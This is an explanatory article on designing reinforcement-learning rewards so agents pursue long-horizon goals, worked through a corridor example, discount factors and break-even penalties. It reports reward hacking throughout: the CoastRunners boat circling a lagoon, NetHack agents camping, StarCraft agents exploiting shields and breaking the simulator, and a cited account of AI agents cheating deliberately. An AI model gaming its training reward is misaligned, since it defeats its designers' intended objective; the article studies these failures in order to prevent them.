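# Designing rewards that keep reinforcement-learning agents on long-horizon goals when short-term behaviours tempt them

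## Rewards, discounting and tempting short-term behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The designer writes the rule that assigns the reward, and the program develops its behaviour through training. Problems arise when some behaviour earns reward sooner, or more easily, than the difficult outcome the designer intended. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known early case, a boat in the racing game CoastRunners, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

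Most people who play CoastRunners think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and progress around the course earns nothing directly. OpenAI assumed the score would still reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The program it trained found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although the boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

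The fault lay in the combination of the scoring rule and the racetrack. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that rewarding a player for collecting items along a path looks like a reasonable way to get the player to follow it. But if the items come back, the player can keep earning rewards without moving along the path. They think the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had no lagoon. They did not test this, but it fits the mechanism, and it means that nobody can vet a reward rule by reading the rule alone.

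### The parts of a reinforcement-learning problem

The agent is the program that learns and acts, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which describes its current situation. For the boat, the state might include its position, its speed and which targets are standing. The agent then takes an action, such as steering left, and the environment returns the next state and a single number, the reward. The cycle then repeats. An episode is one complete run of this process from a starting state to an end, such as one race.

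An agent's policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state. Many policies instead assign probabilities to actions, so in a given state the agent might steer left 70% of the time and right 30%. Training changes the policy based on the rewards the agent receives.

What the agent is trained to accumulate is the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode after discounting. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, then

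Return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward at step t counts for γ to the power t of its face value. With γ = 0.95, a reward loses 5 percent of its remaining weight for every step of delay. When γ is close to 0 almost nothing matters except the next reward or two. When γ is close to 1 a reward far off counts for nearly as much as one now. (Some textbooks start counting one step later. That multiplies every return by the same constant and changes no comparison between policies.)

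Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.95. But a designer who picks γ for convenience also decides how much a distant goal is worth. In a task with one large reward at the end, that choice matters as much as the size of the reward.

The environment or the policy usually involves some chance, so the same policy can earn different returns in different episodes. The value of a policy is its expected return, which is the average return over all possible episodes, weighted by their probability. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy, so a chess position that a grandmaster would win can be worth very little to a beginner.

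The agent does not know these values at the start, so it estimates them from what it has tried. It must keep choosing between repeating the actions that have produced the most reward so far and exploring, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know well. Exploring lowers reward in the short run, but without it an agent that has found one source of reward cannot discover a better one.

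A long-horizon goal is an outcome that takes many correct steps to reach and is rewarded only late in the episode, which makes learning harder. Dharna and colleagues write that in Pokémon Red, a role-playing video game, an agent may perform tens of thousands of actions before it earns a significant reward, such as the badge for defeating a gym leader. The learning algorithm must then estimate which of those actions helped, which researchers call the credit assignment problem.

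### What the designer pays for and what the designer wants

The training reward is the number the agent receives at each step and is trained to accumulate. The intended objective is what the designer wants achieved, whether or not the training reward expresses it. In CoastRunners, the training reward was the score and the intended objective was to finish the race.

In practice, designers often cannot reward only the intended objective. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player must reach the bottom of the dungeon, take an amulet and carry it back to the surface. A computer can easily detect this achievement, but agents reach it so rarely that they cannot learn from a reward for it alone. Researchers therefore commonly train NetHack agents on the game's score, which also goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level. In a 2021 NetHack competition, according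 to Dharna and colleagues, many of the high-scoring agents learned to stay in the early levels and kill monsters there repeatedly.

A tempting behaviour competes with the goal and earns reward sooner or more easily. Camping in the early levels of NetHack and circling the lagoon are both examples. Some papers call the place where such a behaviour earns reward a distractor. "Tempting" describes how the rewards are laid out and doesn't imply an inner struggle. The NetHack agents had no information that anyone disapproved of camping.

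One remedy is a penalty, a negative term that the designer adds to the training reward whenever a specified behaviour occurs. A penalty of size p, where p is positive, reduces the reward for a step from r to r − p. The designer also needs a detector, which is a rule, program or model that decides whether the behaviour has occurred. For the boat, a designer might subtract p each time it hit a target that it had already hit on the same lap, and the detector would be a few lines of code that keep a list of those targets. Detection is easy in a game but much harder for a behaviour such as "wasting time".

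Lagoon-circling is also an instance of reward hacking, which means earning a high training reward in a way that defeats the intended objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave the idea its first formal definition. They compare two reward functions, a proxy (here, the training reward) and a true reward (a numerical version of the intended objective). The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

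J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the value of a policy under the reward named. In words, a switch from π to π′ looks like an improvement by the proxy and is a change for the worse by the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares about all three rooms equally, so each clean room has a true reward of 1. If the proxy reward used in training counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The proxy ranks the two plans in the wrong order, which makes this pair of proxy and true rewards hackable. An incomplete proxy is not always hackable, though. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, it still omits the kitchen but never reverses the true ranking of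 any two sets of rooms.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are considered, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant and so ranks nothing. Two reward functions count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however unlikely training is to encounter that pair, and Skalse and colleagues call this definition conservative. The theorem doesn't give the probability that an agent will go wrong, but it gives designers reason to assume that bad policies exist under almost any practical training reward, and to ask which of them training is likely to reach.

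*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) still uses the same division into proxy and true reward, applying it to a small simulated cleaning task. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) traces how the behaviour has become more elaborate, from simple exploits like the boat's to deliberate cheating and coordinated cyberattacks by modern AI agents.

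Tempting short-term behaviour and reward hacking overlap but are not the same. An agent that settles for a small early reward and misses a much larger later one does badly by both the designer's standard and the training reward.

### A corridor with two rewards

Real games are too complex to calculate exactly, so the example here is an invented one, small enough to work out by hand. An agent starts on one square of a corridor and moves one square left or right at each step. The goal is d = 20 steps to the right and gives a reward of G = 10. A tempting reward, r, is k = 2 steps to the left. No other square gives a reward, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either reward. The discount factor is γ = 0.95. The figures below are calculated from these values and are not results from a trained agent.

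An agent that walks straight to the goal collects 10 at step 20. Seen from the start, that payment is worth

γ²⁰ × G = 0.95²⁰ × 10 = 0.3585 × 10 = 3.585.

Discounting removes nearly two thirds of the goal's face value. The tempting reward loses far less because it is only two steps away, so it is worth 0.95² × r, or 0.9025r. Each unit of reward on the left therefore counts for about two and a half times as much as a unit on the right. I leave r unspecified for now because what happens next depends on its size.

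These weights are very sensitive to the discount factor, as the same sum with two other values shows.

| Discount factor γ | Weight of a reward 2 steps away | Weight of a reward 20 steps away | Worth of the goal at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.810 | 0.122 | 1.216 |
| 0.95 | 0.903 | 0.358 | 3.585 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.818 | 8.179 |

The value of 3.585 is for an agent that already knows the way to the goal. Suppose that an untrained agent moves left or right with equal probability at every step, a crude but common form of exploration. Its chance of reaching the right-hand end first is its distance from the left-hand end divided by the distance between the two ends, which is 2/22, or one in eleven. In the other ten episodes out of eleven, it reaches the tempting reward first, which ends the episode. The walks that reach the goal take 160 steps on average. After discounting, the goal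 contributes only about 0.011 to the value of the random policy, compared with 3.585 for the policy that walks straight there in the same corridor with the same rewards.

The three targets in the boat's lagoon reappeared, but in the corridor the agent can collect r only once, and doing so ends the episode. If the agent could collect r repeatedly, each collection would add its own discounted term to the return, and the left-hand side would be worth more.

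Suppose a designer trains an agent in this corridor and it keeps going left. Before adding a penalty, the designer needs to know why. Going left may earn the higher return, or the agent may have found the nearby reward before it learned the way to the distant one. The designer also needs to know how large the penalty p must be before going left stops being the better choice, and what else the penalty will affect, since a change to the reward can alter more behaviour than intended. The makers of a training environment based on the strategy game StarCraft II had a similar problem with a reward rather than a penalty. They rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, and the agents learned to let the enemy's shields regenerate so that they could damage them again. Dharna and colleagues report that after the researchers patched this exploit, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

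## Finding out why the agent takes the short-term behaviour

The agent in the corridor may keep going left because of a specification problem or a learning problem. In a specification problem, the nearby reward gives a higher return than the goal, so even a perfect learner would go left, and more training will only make the agent go left more reliably. CoastRunners had this problem, since the boat scored more by circling the lagoon than anyone could by finishing the course normally. In a learning problem, the goal gives the higher return, but the agent settles on the nearby reward before it learns to reach the goal.

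These problems need different fixes. If the problem is in the specification, the designer has to change the rewards, for example by adding a penalty or raising the reward for the goal. In a learning problem, the rewards already favour the goal, but the agent lacks experience of reaching it. A penalty may make the nearby reward less attractive, but it doesn't show the agent how to reach the goal.

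To tell them apart, the designer compares the expected returns, under the training reward, of a policy that reaches the goal and one that follows the tempting behaviour. Neither policy has to come from training. In a small environment, the designer can calculate both returns by hand. In a larger one, the designer can script each policy or ask a person to play it, then average the returns over many episodes.

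### Comparing returns before training

Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, calls a comparison of this kind the most powerful method he knows for finding faults in a reward function. He and four colleagues applied it to published reward functions for self-driving cars, without training any agents. They imagined one drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination, and another in which the car never leaves its parking space. People would prefer the parked car. But suppose a reward function adds 1 for each stretch of progress and subtracts 1 for a crash. A car that completes four stretches and then crashes gets 4 − 1 = 3, and the parked car gets 0. Of the nine published reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash the higher return.

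The comparison has to include failures. Knox gives an example in which a successful drive returns 10, a crash −50 and staying parked 0, which ranks the outcomes correctly. But a policy that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on 10% has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so it still beats staying parked. Driving has the higher expected return as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six.

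Knox and his colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, repeatedly training an agent, looking at its behaviour and adjusting the rewards. This makes it hard to tell whether the reward function or the learning algorithm is at fault, because a flaw in either can make the other look bad. In a related study, experts wrote rewards for a simulated world in which an agent moves between food and water. One participant tried a reward function with which a standard algorithm, DDQN, scored 138,092 on average, but then chose a different one, with which the same algorithm scored 1,031.

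In the same study, 53% of the experts submitted reward functions whose best policies did badly when food and water were 15 steps apart. No learning algorithm could have fixed this, because the rewards themselves were misspecified. Most of the experts (83%) had ranked the agent's possible conditions from best to worst and given each a number, without adding up the reward the agent would collect over time. One of them gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, so an agent could stay by the water and keep drinking, collecting that reward repeatedly without ever finding food.

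### Three temptations in the corridor

A small reward that repeats can outweigh a large one that doesn't. In the corridor example, the goal is still 20 steps to the right with a reward of 10, and the discount factor is still 0.95, so walking straight to the goal is worth about 3.6.

Suppose first that the square two steps to the left gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. Going there has a discounted value of 0.95² × 5 = 4.51, so the agent is right to do it, even though the goal's reward is twice as large. The goal would be the better choice only if the nearby reward were less than 3.97.

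Now suppose the square doesn't end the episode but pays 0.3 at every step the agent spends there, starting when it arrives at step 2. If the agent stays for good, its return is

0.3 × (γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + …) = 0.3 × γ²/(1 − γ) = 0.3 × 18.05 = 5.42.

Each payment is only 3% of the reward at the goal, but staying beats both the goal and the one-off reward of 5.

In a third version, the agent can collect the left-hand reward once and then go on to the goal. The detour takes two steps out and two steps back, so the agent reaches the goal at step 24 instead of step 20, and the goal's discounted value falls by 0.665, from 3.585 to 2.920. A reward of r at step 2 is worth 0.9025r, so the detour increases the total return if r is more than 0.74. The agent still reaches the goal, and the designer may not mind the delay. But anyone who watched only the first two steps could not tell this agent from one that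 has given up on the goal.

The table shows the return from each choice at three discount factors, with a reward of 1 for the detour.

| Discount factor γ | Straight to the goal | One-off reward of 5 | Staying for 0.3 a step | Detour for 1, then the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.22 | 4.05 | 2.43 | 1.61 |
| 0.95 | 3.59 | 4.51 | 5.42 | 3.82 |
| 0.99 | 8.18 | 4.90 | 29.40 | 8.84 |

### What a higher discount factor does

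Since discounting shrinks the goal's value, a designer might try raising the discount factor. This works for the one-off reward. The two choices have equal value when 5γ² = 10γ²⁰, which means γ¹⁸ = 0.5, or γ ≈ 0.962. Above that, the goal is the better choice. At γ = 0.99, it is worth 8.18, compared with 4.90 for the one-off reward.

Raising the discount factor makes the problem worse, because it gives more weight to later rewards and the agent can collect the staying reward indefinitely. At γ = 0.99, staying is worth 29.4 and the goal 8.2. Lowering the discount factor doesn't help either. The goal is worth more only if the reward per step for staying is less than 10γ¹⁸(1 − γ), which never rises above 0.199. Staying gives 0.3 a step, so no discount factor makes the goal the better choice. A time limit can, because if every episode ends after 30 steps and γ = 0.99, staying is worth only about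 7.4, which is less than the goal's 8.2.

The detour also becomes more attractive at 0.99. A four-step delay now reduces the discounted return so little that the detour is worthwhile for any reward above 0.33, compared with 0.74 before. So a designer who raises the discount factor to remove one temptation should recalculate the others.

Knox has a smaller example of the same effect, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two loops. One gives a reward of 1 immediately and the other gives 2 a step later. The second is better only if γ is above 0.5. He recommends calculating how long it takes for a reward to shrink to a tenth of its undiscounted value, which is log(0.1)/log(γ) steps. That is about 45 steps at γ = 0.95 and 229 at γ = 0.99. A self-driving car that makes ten decisions a second takes 229 steps in 23 seconds, so even at γ = 0.99 an event a minute away has almost no effect on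 what the car learns.

Knox also warns that a project often has two discount factors. One belongs to the task and determines how the designer scores the finished agent. The other is a setting of the learning algorithm, usually 0.99 or lower in the deep-learning papers he has seen, because a lower value makes learning more stable. A designer who wants to explain what the agent learned should use the algorithm's discount factor to compare returns. In the corridor, the goal is worth 10 without discounting and the one-off reward is worth 5, so a designer who looks only at total rewards would see nothing wrong. But an algorithm that uses a discount factor of 0.95 trains the agent to go left.

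The returns being compared should also be calculated from the rewards the learner receives, because some algorithms clip rewards, or limit them to a fixed range. In Knox's example, a designer sets a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. If the algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the penalty for a collision is only as large as the reward for arriving.

### When the goal pays more and the agent still misses it

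If the one-off reward in the corridor is 3 instead of 5, going left is worth 2.71 and going to the goal is worth 3.59. The goal is then the better choice, so an agent that keeps going left has a learning problem.

An inefficient demonstration can make a learning problem look like a specification problem. A person who takes 30 steps to reach the goal gets a return of only 2.15, less than the tempting behaviour's 2.71. One policy that reaches the goal and earns more than the tempting behaviour is enough to establish a learning problem. To establish a specification problem, the designer needs some reason to believe that no policy could reach the goal much more efficiently than the demonstration.

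An agent gets stuck because of the rewards it receives early in training. After discounting, a left-hand reward of 3 contributes 1.57 to the expected return of an agent that moves at random, about 140 times as much as the goal does. So a learning algorithm that reinforces whatever has earned reward will reinforce almost nothing except going left. A higher discount factor would make each success count for more, but random movement would still reach the goal first in only one episode out of eleven.

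Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested several learning methods on three small tasks of this kind. In each, the goal gives a reward of 1 and a distractor gives 0.01, and the agent can collect either reward repeatedly.

The first task is a chain of squares much like the corridor. The goal is 20 squares to the right of the start and the distractor is 15 squares to the left. An episode lasts at most 40 steps, and 5% of the agent's moves go the wrong way. The second task is a grid of four rooms, with the goal in the top-right corner and the distractor in the bottom-left room. In the third task, the agent moves along a line and must pick up the correct key out of ten at one end before going to the goal at the other. If it reaches the goal without the correct key, its reward is 0.01 instead of 1.

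None of these is a specification problem. Episodes last at most 60 steps, and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that received 0.01 at every step of the longest episode would have a return of 0.45, while a single reward of 1 at the last step is worth 0.55. So an agent that can reach the goal reliably within the episode gets a higher return there than at the distractor, and any agent that stays with the distractor has failed to learn.

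Devidze's method, EXPLORS, adds two terms to the training reward. One is an exploration bonus for each state, which shrinks as the agent visits that state more often. The other is a learned reward for each action in a state. During training, it rises if the action led to more of the original reward than the agent usually gets from that state, and falls if it led to less. Devidze compared EXPLORS with five alternatives: the original reward alone, the bonus alone, the learned reward alone, and adapted versions of two earlier methods, SORS and LIRPG, which also learn a reward from the agent's experience.

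On the chain, Devidze trained two simple kinds of agent that store a separate number for each state and action: Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action, and REINFORCE, which makes actions more likely when good returns follow them. Of the two, LIRPG works only with REINFORCE. Devidze used REINFORCE for the room task and a version of it with a small neural network for the key task. Devidze averaged the results over 20 runs for the chain and the rooms and 30 runs for the keys, and scored every agent on the original reward, whichever reward it had trained on.

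EXPLORS did best on all three tasks. On the chain with the distractor, the three methods that relied on a learned reward without a bonus (SORS, LIRPG and the learned reward alone) could fail or end up with a poor policy. On the key task with distractors, they did worse than no shaping. This makes sense because, until the agent reaches the goal, the only reward it has experienced is the distractor's 0.01, so the learned reward pushes it further towards the distractor. The experiments cover only distractors of 0 and 0.01 and include no penalties, but they show that extra reward can strengthen a temptation even when the goal's reward is a hundred times as large.

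### How long the agent takes to find the goal

Devidze also states a theorem about how long a simplified algorithm takes to learn on a chain where only the goal gives a reward. It therefore measures how much distance slows learning, not how much temptation does. The chain has n₁ squares to the right of the start and n₂ to the left. The last column uses the experiment's sizes, n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40.

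| Added to the training reward | Steps to learn the best policy, by the theorem | With n₁ = 20, n₂ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | at least 2^(n₁ − 1) on average | at least 524,288 |
| Bonus only | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 1,240 |
| Learned reward only | at least 2^(n₁ − 1) on average | at least 524,288 |
| Bonus and learned reward | at most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | at most 62 |

The bonus helps the agent find the goal faster because it walks all the way to one end and then to the other, instead of wandering back and forth. But each time the agent reaches the goal, it learns the value of only one more square along the route, so it needs 20 successes. The learned reward marks the whole route after the first success. With both, the agent finds the goal quickly and needs to find it only once.

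The figure of 524,288 is too high for an agent that moves left or right at random until it has found the goal. The proof adds up the chances of reaching the goal in 20, 22, 24 and more steps, but it counts only one route of each length. There are 20 routes of 22 steps, and the number grows rapidly with length. The standard formulas for random walks give a much lower figure. A walk that starts 20 steps from one end and 41 from the other lasts 20 × 41 = 820 steps on average and finishes at the nearer end 41 times out of 61. The first success therefore takes about 820 × 61/41 = 1,220 steps, and all 20 successes take about 11,700.

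By this calculation, the agent needs about 1,220 steps with the learned reward alone, roughly the same as with the bonus alone. Combining the two is still far faster, but the improvement over the unaided agent is a factor of about 190 rather than 8,000. The exponential figure would be reasonable in a corridor where any wrong step sent the agent back to the start, because it would then need 20 correct moves in a row by chance. Designers judging how hard a distant goal is to find should consider how many mistakes the route allows as well as its length.

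### What agents learned in deceptive games

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, studied what agents do when early rewards lead them away from better ones. They used four simple video games whose rewards were designed to point away from the best policy. For each game, they trained five agents from the pixels on the screen using A2C, a popular algorithm at the time, with its default settings. They compared these agents with planning programs that could look ahead using a simulator of the game.

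In DeceptiCoins, the agent chooses between a path with coins close by and a path with more coins further away, and it can't turn back. It learned the better path on the smallest level and, more slowly, on the second. On the third level it took the near path and scored 2.0, while one of the planning programs averaged 4.0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the larger total would have to arrive about 69 steps later to be worth less than the smaller one. The levels are small, so the agent most likely took the near path because of a learning problem, not because of discounting.

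The game Flower rewards patience, because seeds are worth nothing at first and grow into flowers worth up to 10 points. Whenever the agent picks one, a new seed starts to grow. The agent's score rose as it learned where the flowers were, then dropped sharply because it had become so quick at making a circuit through all of them that they no longer had time to grow. It averaged 229 points, compared with 605 for the best planning program. A designer wouldn't need to write a separate policy for comparison here, because the training record already includes an earlier, slower version of the agent that scored higher.

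In Invest, the agent can give points to three bankers and get more back later. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps, the red banker turns 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue banker turns 5 into 10 after 90. Early in training, the agent reached all three by accident and scored fairly well. Then it learned to avoid the immediate loss, giving up first the blue banker, then the red, then the green, and its score fell. Later it went back to using only the green banker.

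Bontrager and colleagues treat this as a failure to connect a delayed reward with the action that caused it. But discounting may explain part of it. At a discount factor of 0.99, a common default, the three investments are worth

green: −3 + 0.99³⁰ × 5 = 0.70
red: −7 + 0.99⁶⁰ × 15 = 1.21
blue: −5 + 0.99⁹⁰ × 10 = −0.95.

If the agents trained with that value, they were right to drop the blue banker and wrong to drop the red one. The same game would then have both a specification problem and a learning problem, so a designer would have to test each temptation separately.

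The paper's title comes from how the agents dealt with the green banker. All five invested, ran to a far corner, waited there for the money and then ran back to invest again. The run took about as long as the banker took to pay, and the agents had apparently learned to associate the corner with the payment. They could have reinvested sooner by standing next to the banker.

The last game, WaferThinMints, gives the agent 1 point for each of the first nine mints it eats. The tenth kills it and subtracts 20 points. The agents averaged −6.2, but they were still improving when training stopped after five million frames, so the low score may be due more to the length of training than to the temptation. All of these results date from 2019 and cover a single algorithm, and Bontrager and colleagues noted that newer variants might solve the games.

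A temptation can also depend on how many agents are competing for it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) presents a large collection of games for groups of learning agents, some of which involve simple chemistry. The agents carry molecules around and bring them together to react. They earn the most if, as a group, they keep several cycles of reactions running and supplied with energy. Some versions also contain distractor molecules. Any agent that holds one gets a low, steady reward, like the corridor's staying reward.

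Agapiou and colleagues describe holding a distractor as a "shallow local optimum", meaning a policy that is better than similar policies but much worse than the best one. They write that agents learn it very easily and then often find it very difficult to explore anything else. One version has plenty of distractors, while another has fewer distractors than players, so some agents always go without. Agapiou and colleagues expect this scarcity to make it easier for the group to discover the reaction cycles, which suggests limiting the supply of a tempting reward as an alternative to penalising it. However, the version with plentiful distractors has three reaction cycles and the other has two, so a difference in scores between them could not be attributed to scarcity alone.

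## Working out how large the penalty must be

The break-even penalty is the one at which the tempting behaviour and an attempt to reach the goal have equal expected return. Any larger penalty makes the attempt the better choice. The break-even penalty depends on the size and timing of the two rewards and on how often the agent reaches the goal when it tries, since a reward it rarely reaches adds little to its expected return.

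Let q be the agent's current chance of reaching the goal when it tries, and suppose for now that a failed attempt earns nothing. In the corridor, the goal gives G at step d, so an attempt is worth qGγᵈ at the start. The one-off reward on the left gives r at step k, and the designer subtracts p at the same moment, so going left is worth (r − p)γᵏ. The attempt is the better choice when

qGγᵈ > (r − p)γᵏ, which rearranges to p > r − qGγ^(d−k).

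The only distance in the formula is the gap between the two rewards, which is 18 steps in the corridor. Discounted over 18 steps at γ = 0.95, the goal's reward of 10 is worth 3.97. With r = 5, an agent that always reaches the goal needs a penalty above 5 − 3.97 = 1.03, and an agent that reaches it a tenth of the time needs one above 5 − 0.397 = 4.60.

If the agent can stay on the left and collect r at every step, the designer subtracts p at every step as well. Staying is then worth (r − p)γᵏ/(1 − γ), and the condition becomes

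p > r − qGγ^(d−k)(1 − γ).

For the detour, the penalty only has to outweigh the reward minus the value lost by reaching the goal four steps late, so p must exceed r − qGγ^(d−k)(1 − γ^(2k)). The table gives the break-even penalty for all three temptations in the corridor.

| Temptation | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off reward of 5 | 1.03 | 3.01 | 4.60 | 5.00 |
| Staying for 0.3 a step | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
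| Detour for 1, then the goal | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

An agent that succeeds one time in ten needs a penalty that cancels more than nine tenths of the temptation, whatever form the temptation takes. If the designer calculates the penalty from the goal's full value, it will suit a fully trained agent but be too small for one still in training, which will keep choosing the tempting behaviour.

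The formula also connects the two problems that the previous section separated. The one-off reward of 3 caused a learning problem, but while q is below 0.76, going left also has a higher expected return than an attempt for the agent as it is now. At q = 0.1, reversing this takes a penalty of 2.60. The penalty is unnecessary once the agent is skilled enough that q is above 0.76.

### Where the agent is and what failure costs

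The distances in the formula are measured from the agent's current position. An agent one step from the tempting square is 21 steps from the goal, and its break-even penalty for the one-off reward is 1.42 even if it is fully competent. For the staying reward, a penalty of 0.11 a step is enough to stop a competent agent from setting off towards it, but an agent already there is 22 steps from the goal, and leaving is worthwhile only if the penalty is above 0.14. Because an exploring agent reaches many positions, the designer should calculate the penalty from the worst one it is likely to reach.

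In a larger environment, the designer can skip q and run a batch of attempts instead. If their average discounted return is A, the one-off temptation needs p > r − A/γᵏ. This also takes account of failures that cost something, which can change the answer completely. Suppose that each failed attempt in the corridor ends in a pit and costs 2 at step 20. For an agent that succeeds one time in ten, an attempt is now worth

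(0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2) × 0.3585 = −0.29.

A penalty above 5.32 would make going left worse than trying for the goal. But an agent that stands still gets 0, which is more than it would get from either. So a larger penalty on going left cannot make this agent try for the goal until it succeeds more than one time in six. The designer has to improve the agent's skill or reduce the loss from failing.

### Penalties that suffice without detailed knowledge

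The break-even formula needs an estimate of the agent's skill and a fairly good map of the environment. Some researchers have derived penalties from cruder information, mostly in work on safety, where the penalised behaviour is entering an unsafe state, such as a collision.

Thomas, Luo and Ma, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), treat unsafe states as traps that the agent never leaves, where it receives −C at every step for ever. They assume that an unsafe action leads to a trap within H* steps, and that after a safe action the agent can always avoid the traps for good. In the worst case, the safe agent receives the lowest ordinary reward, r_min, at every step, and its return is r_min/(1 − γ). The unsafe agent might receive the highest ordinary reward, r_max, for H* steps before it falls into the trap. For the safe action still to come out ahead, it is enough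 that

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^(H*) − r_max.

With ordinary rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 if the trap is at most 10 steps away, 1.73 if it is 100 steps away and 151 if it is 500 steps away. The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay between the mistake and its consequence. These values assume that the agent receives −C at every step from the violation onward, forever. If the episode ends at the violation instead, the designer needs a single penalty of C/(1 − γ), which is 100 times as large when γ = 0.99.

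Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, removed discounting and allowed for chance. Their tasks end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state, and they call a policy safe if no other policy has a lower probability of ending in an unsafe state. They propose giving the agent a reward just below the following value, the Minmax penalty, whenever it enters one:

min{R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) × D/C}.

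R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest rewards per step. D, the diameter, is the longest expected episode length over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. C, the controllability, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. Apart from the penalty, the rewards two policies earn can differ by at most (R_MAX − R_MIN) × D. If the safer policy avoids the unsafe state in only a fraction C more of its episodes, the penalty has to be 1/C times that difference to make up for it.

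Their smallest example has an unsafe state one step from the start and a goal two steps away, with a reward of −1 per step. An agent that enters the unsafe state gets −1 and one that reaches the goal gets −2, so the unsafe state must cost more than 2. The formula gives exactly −2. If chance sends the agent the wrong way 40% of the time, C falls from 1 to 0.2, which multiplies the required penalty by five even before counting the longer episodes. (Taken literally, the definition gives C = 0 wherever two different policies are equally safe. The formula makes sense only if C compares policies whose safety differs.)

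In the corridor, the Minmax penalty is far larger than necessary. The theorem requires the total reward of an agent that wanders for ever to fall without limit, so we remove the discounting and give a reward of −0.1 at each step. The longest direct walk is 21 steps, so the formula gives (−0.1 − 10) × 21 = −212.1. To bring the tempting reward of 5 below that, the designer must subtract more than 217. Yet a competent agent needs no penalty, because it gets about 8 by going to the goal and about 5 by going left. The bound is so large because it allows for an agent that receives the goal's reward at every step, whereas in the corridor the agent can receive it only once.

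This example also contradicts half of the theorem. Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that any reward above the Minmax value produces unsafe policies, but in the corridor the goal is already the best choice at a reward of +5. Their formula gives a penalty that is large enough, but a smaller one may also work.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tried penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid where the agent starts next to lava and a quarter of its moves are replaced with random ones. The reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step. With small penalties, the agents learned to end the episode early by entering the lava, while large penalties slowed learning. In a harder simulated task, a robot had to move around obstacles, and a collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. TRPO, a standard algorithm, learned to take risky short cuts. When the researchers replaced the −1 with an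 estimate of the Minmax penalty that the program updated as it learned, the robot collided much less often, but its returns were also lower.

In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), Massiani and colleagues study the same question for control systems, asking how penalties can produce a value function that respects safety limits. They use viability theory, which studies the set of states from which a system can stay within its limits indefinitely. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop in time is already outside that set, although it hasn't hit anything. This affects how large the penalty must be, because the agent has to learn to avoid entering such states even though the penalty arrives only later.

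All three approaches suit a temptation that ends the episode or that the agent cannot undo. They suit the boat's lagoon poorly because the boat could leave at any time.

### Ordering good and bad states

*Tiered Reward*, by Zhou, Raman and colleagues, first defines which policies a designer would clearly want. In the simplest case, every state is an obstacle, a goal or background. One policy dominates another if, by every time step, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and is strictly better on one of these measures at some time step. A policy is acceptable if no other policy dominates it.

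Ranking the rewards in the right order isn't enough to guarantee such a policy. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of rewards for a small grid with lava, each with the lowest reward for lava and the highest for the goal. In 90.5% of them, the best policy was one that some other policy dominated. They prove that the following condition is sufficient in any environment of this kind:

r_obstacle < r_background/(1 − γ) < r_goal.

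The middle term is the return from wandering in the background forever. An obstacle must be worse than that and a goal must be better. Ordinary squares in the corridor give 0, so the tempting square must give less than 0 after the penalty. With r = 5, that means p > 5, and 5 is also the break-even penalty for an agent with no chance of reaching the goal. A designer who knows the corridor and has a competent agent could use a penalty of 1.03, but the general rule requires a larger one because it has to work without knowledge of the layout.

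The condition sets no limit on how bad an obstacle can be, and the ordering doesn't rule out inaction. Suppose every route to the goal carries some risk of hitting lava. A policy that never moves has a lower risk, so no policy that takes one of those routes can dominate it. If the penalty for lava is high enough, staying put becomes the best policy and still meets Zhou and colleagues' standard.

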